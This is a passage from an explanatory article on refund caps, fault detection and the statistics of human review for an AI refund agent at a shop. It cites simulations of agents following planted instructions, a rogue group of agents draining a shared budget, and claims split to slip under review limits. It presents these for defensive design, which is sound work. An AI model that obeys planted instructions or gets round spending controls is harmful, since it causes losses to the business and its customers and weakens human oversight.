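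This calculation uses the size of the loss as well as the chance of error. The agent's own confidence would be a worse guide, because a doubtful $20 refund would be treated the same as a doubtful $2,000 one. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulation, using the same amount of computing for each. Harmful side effects occurred in 14.8% of tasks when the software checked the actions most likely to be wrong, and in 7.0% when it also considered the possible damage and whether the action could be undone. The simulation relied on assumptions about how well each kind of check works, so it supports the ranking more than the exact figures.

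### The cumulative cap

With a $100 cap, the agent pays $31,000 a day without review, or about $2,580 an hour over the 12 busy hours. The shop gives it an allowance that refills at $3,000 an hour and holds at most $6,000. If the allowance is full when a two-hour rush starts, the agent can pay $12,000 in refunds during the rush ($6,000 held plus $6,000 refilled), more than twice the normal amount.

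The agent can pay out at most b + rD = $6,000 + 4 × $3,000 = $18,000 during a four-hour fault, which the owner could absorb even if the shop recovered nothing. If nobody notices the fault for 24 hours, the maximum is $78,000. The shop can therefore allow this refill rate only while someone is watching. It stops the refill outside the busy hours, so the agent can pay out no more than $6,000 before morning if a fault starts at night.

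To keep the maximum at $18,000, the refill rate must be at most ($18,000 − $6,000) ÷ D.

| Time to detect a fault | Highest refill rate |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | $12,000 an hour |
| 2 hours | $6,000 an hour |
| 4 hours | $3,000 an hour |
| 24 hours | $500 an hour |

If detection took 24 hours, the agent could pay out only $12,000 a day, even with the refill running all night. The other $19,000 of small refunds would go to staff, adding about 580 reviews and roughly $3,500 in costs a day.

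Faster detection is much cheaper than that. Suppose an employee checks 14 randomly chosen refunds from the previous two hours, six times a day, at a total cost of $504. If a fault makes a fifth of refunds wrong, the sample from each full two-hour period after the fault starts has a 94% chance of revealing at least one error, even if the employee misses one error in ten. The employee would usually detect the fault within four hours. About one sample in eight will also reveal an error on a normal day, so a single error should prompt a second sample before anyone stops the agent.

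Stopping the agent once losses reach a set amount is less safe, because the shop learns about losses late. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated this kind of cutoff, a circuit breaker, for a fleet of purchasing agents. Losses reached 1.03 times the company's limit when information was instant, and 2.2 times the limit when it was delayed by as long as the burst of purchases lasted.

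A cumulative cap also has a drawback if normal work often reaches it. When Zhang and colleagues added a risk budget to their system and kept the amount of computing the same, the share of tasks with a harmful side effect rose from 7.0% to 11.8%. Once the budget ran out, the system used its checks on low-risk actions late in a task. The shop should use its cumulative cap to stop faults and its per-action cap to decide which refunds to review.

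Refunds that staff approve need a separate allowance. If they shared the agent's allowance, three legitimate $2,000 refunds could empty it. If they had no limit, a careless reviewer could approve any amount, as on the Ronin bridge. Mohammadi proposes the same separation, with a limit on how much reviewers can approve and a record of each exception. This shop's approved refunds normally total $36,000 a day, so a daily limit of $50,000 would leave some room.

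### What counts as one refund

Suppose a customer splits a $2,000 claim into twenty $100 refunds. Each refund is within the per-action cap, and the total expected loss is 20 × $0.80 = $16. A single $2,000 refund has an expected loss of $48 and goes to staff for review. Splitting the claim therefore avoids the review and lowers the estimated loss, because the shop's error rate is lower for small refunds.

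The shop should add the twenty refunds together and treat them as one $2,000 claim. The aggregation boundary, which Chen calls the underwriting boundary, has to cover four things:

- **The customer.** All orders by the same customer count toward one total.
- **Linked accounts.** Accounts that share a payment card, phone number or address also share a total. A match leads to a review, not a refusal.
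- **A rolling 30 days.** The total never resets at midnight or at the end of the month.
- **All copies of the agent.** A customer who moves from the web chat to email doesn't get a new allowance.

The shop allows each group of linked accounts $300 of automatic refunds in 30 days. Three of the twenty refunds go out, and the other 17 go to staff as one case. Reviewing them together costs $6, while 17 separate reviews would cost $102 and might hide the pattern. If ten honest customers a day exceed $300, their reviews add $60 a day, which the shop should compare with the losses it finds. Chen's no-splitting theorem doesn't cover unlinked accounts, so only the fleet-wide allowance limits what those accounts can collect.

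Mohammadi tested a shared budget with fifty simulated purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company could tolerate an exposure of $250,000 a day. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, every order passed the check against its agent's individual limit. The fleet exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. With a thousand agents, it reached 48 times the limit. A shared budget kept the fleet within the limit in every run.

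In another test, an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into small payments. Individual limits let through the full amount, while the shared budget allowed $459,000, however finely the attacker split it. The total exceeded $250,000 because the budget counted each dollar paid as 52 cents of likely loss. If the budget had counted only half the loss it should have, the fleet would have exceeded its limit in 32% of runs. The refund shop avoids this by counting every dollar in full.

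These are simulations, but real logs support the assumption that agents act together. Mohammadi examined runs from AgentDojo, which tests how agents respond to planted instructions. When agents working on different tasks met the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same outside action.

When copies of an agent share an allowance, one faulty copy can use it all up. In Mohammadi's simulation, a rogue group of agents cut the work of a properly behaving group to 48% of normal. Limiting each group to 60% of the total budget raised this to 89%. If the shop runs separate agents for chat and email, it could apply the same 60% limit, allowing each at most $3,600 of the $6,000 burst and $1,800 of the hourly refill.

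A customer who spreads out refund claims can stay within the rolling window and still collect about $3,650 a year without review. Mohammadi found a similar weakness in budgets that reset, which let through 72% of a slow, steady attack. Mohammadi also found that a longer budget for the whole fleet either blocked too much work or made no difference. A yearly cap per customer is more practical, because few honest customers need $1,000 of automatic refunds in a year.

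### When to raise the cap

Automating the $2,000 refunds pays only if the expected loss that a review prevents is below $6:

90% × error rate × 80% × $2,000 < $6

The error rate must therefore be below about 0.42%. The agent's assumed rate is 3%, so it would have to make about one-seventh as many errors. The shop would probably need a better model or an automatic check against its returns records.

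Suppose the shop makes such a change and then sees no errors in n cases. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3, and p ≈ 3/n

*Missing data as data* describes the range from 0 to 3/n as a 95% confidence interval and credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. To reach an upper limit of 0.42%, the shop needs about 720 clean cases, or 72 days at ten a day.

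Medical researchers commonly use the rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero also depends on how carefully people looked. The shop's staff miss one error in ten, so the shop needs 800 clean reviews, which take 80 days. The rule also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Errors in large refunds may have different causes from errors in small ones, so thousands of clean $20 refunds don't count toward the shop's 800.

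A shop that wants more certainty can replace the 3 with a larger number, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains. For 99% confidence, that number is about 4.6, and the shop needs about 1,230 clean reviews.

Zhang and colleagues use a more general formula that also works when there are some errors. For a single threshold and 95% confidence, it adds √(3 ÷ 2n) to the observed error rate to allow for chance, where n is the number of cases. After 720 cases, this allowance is still 4.6 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.42 points takes about 86,000 cases, or almost 24 years at ten a day. The rule of three needs far fewer cases because it applies only when there are no errors.

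A perfect record is hard to achieve, though. Even an agent with a 0.1% error rate has about a 49% chance of getting through 800 reviews without a detected error. The shop could allow one error, but would then need about 1,265 reviews.

The shop has to choose the rule before it starts counting. An agent with an error rate of 0.5%, which is too high, has only a 2.7% chance of passing on the first attempt. But if the shop restarts the count after every error, the agent will eventually pass by luck. A second attempt should follow a real change to the agent and start with new cases.

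Automating all ten refunds would also save little, at most $60 a day in reviews. A $2,000 cap would automate the $400 refunds too, bringing the agent's payments to $67,000 a day, or about $5,600 an hour. The refill would have to rise to about $6,000 an hour, so the shop would have to detect faults within two hours to keep the maximum at $18,000.

### What a clean record can't show

The rule of three assumes that future cases resemble past ones. An attacker can exploit this by waiting for a higher cap, as in bust-out fraud. The 800 reviews put an upper bound on the error rate for ordinary customers but don't cover a trick that nobody has used yet, so the cumulative and per-customer caps should stay in place.

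Cases must also be independent. Zhang and colleagues use only one action from each task to set a threshold, because actions in the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The shop should count only one refund per customer. Fifty clean refunds for the same recalled product also provide less evidence than fifty unrelated ones.

A model update restarts the count because the old record measures a different model's error rate. IMDA lists model updates among the changes that may require a full governance review. If the shop changes models every two months, it will never collect 800 cases at ten a day, so staff will have to keep handling the $2,000 refunds.

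The shop can write the whole procedure down before the agent starts:

1. Start with a per-action cap of $100 and review every larger refund.
2. Record the model, tools and instructions in use, and start the count from zero.
3. Count only $2,000 refunds, one per customer, and have staff decide each case without seeing the agent's answer.
4. After 800 reviews with no errors, check that the shop can detect a fault within two hours. If it can, let the agent pay half of the $2,000 refunds, chosen at random, and keep reviewing the rest.
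5. If the reviewed half stays within the target for another 80 days, let the agent pay them all, apart from a random sample.
6. After any wrong $2,000 payment, return to the $100 cap automatically. Only a named person can raise it again.
7. After a change of model, tools or important instructions, return to step 1.

Standing approvals can undermine this procedure. AWS describes approvals in which a reviewer accepts a type of action once and the agent can then repeat it without asking. If an employee approves "refunds for returned laptops" this way, the agent may be able to pay $2,000 refunds after one review instead of 800 reviews. Like any other exception, each standing approval needs a total limit and an end date.

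### Two assumptions that could be wrong

The catch rate and the cost of a review are both uncertain. The table changes one at a time.

| | Original assumptions | Staff catch 60% | A review costs $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything, per day | $6,098 | $6,394 | $3,098 |
| Cap of $100, per day | $622 | $842 | $472 |
| Cap of $400, per day | $612 | $756 | $582 |
| No cap, per day | $984 | $984 | $984 |
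| Error rate below which automating $2,000 refunds pays | 0.42% | 0.63% | 0.21% |
| Clean reviews needed | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Most that can leave in four hours | $18,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |

If staff catch only 60% of errors, the $400 cap becomes $86 a day cheaper than the $100 cap. The $100 cap would then be worth its cost only if the shop expected a four-hour fault about once a month. The $400 cap would need a refill of about $4,500 an hour, so the shop would have to detect faults within three hours to stay below its $20,000 limit. If a review costs $3, the $100 cap is better by $110 a day.

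The number of clean reviews needed before skipping review doesn't depend on the share of errors reviewers catch, because two effects cancel out. Careless reviewers miss more errors, so a clean record is weaker evidence that the agent is reliable. But their reviews are also worth less, so the agent doesn't have to be as reliable to justify skipping them. Halving the cost of a review doubles the number needed, because the agent has to be more reliable before skipping a review saves money.

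Reviewing the $2,000 refunds remains worthwhile in every column. At $6 per review, it would stop being worthwhile only if staff caught fewer than one error in eight. The limit on how much money can go out in four hours also stays the same, because it doesn't depend on the quality or cost of reviews.

The shop should therefore measure the catch rate before it settles on $100. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, because a low rate may mean they are approving everything. In this shop, even careful reviewers would reject only about one of the 50 refunds they see each day, so a low rate is weak evidence that they are approving everything.

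Another method is to review a random sample of actions and compare their results with those of unreviewed actions. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) describes an experiment that used this method to measure the effect of reviews across 33 tools in simulated tasks such as sending messages and setting reminders. The results were less precise for tools that the agents rarely used, and averages over a broad group of tools could hide where reviews helped most. The shop's results for large refunds would be similarly imprecise. If it reviewed half of the $400 refunds for two weeks, it would expect only about six errors in each half, too few to distinguish a catch rate of 90% from one of 60%.

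Putting 50 refunds with known errors into the review queue, with payment blocked, would be quicker and would cost $300 in staff time. If staff catch 45 of them, the true catch rate is probably between 78% and 97%, so 60% is very unlikely.
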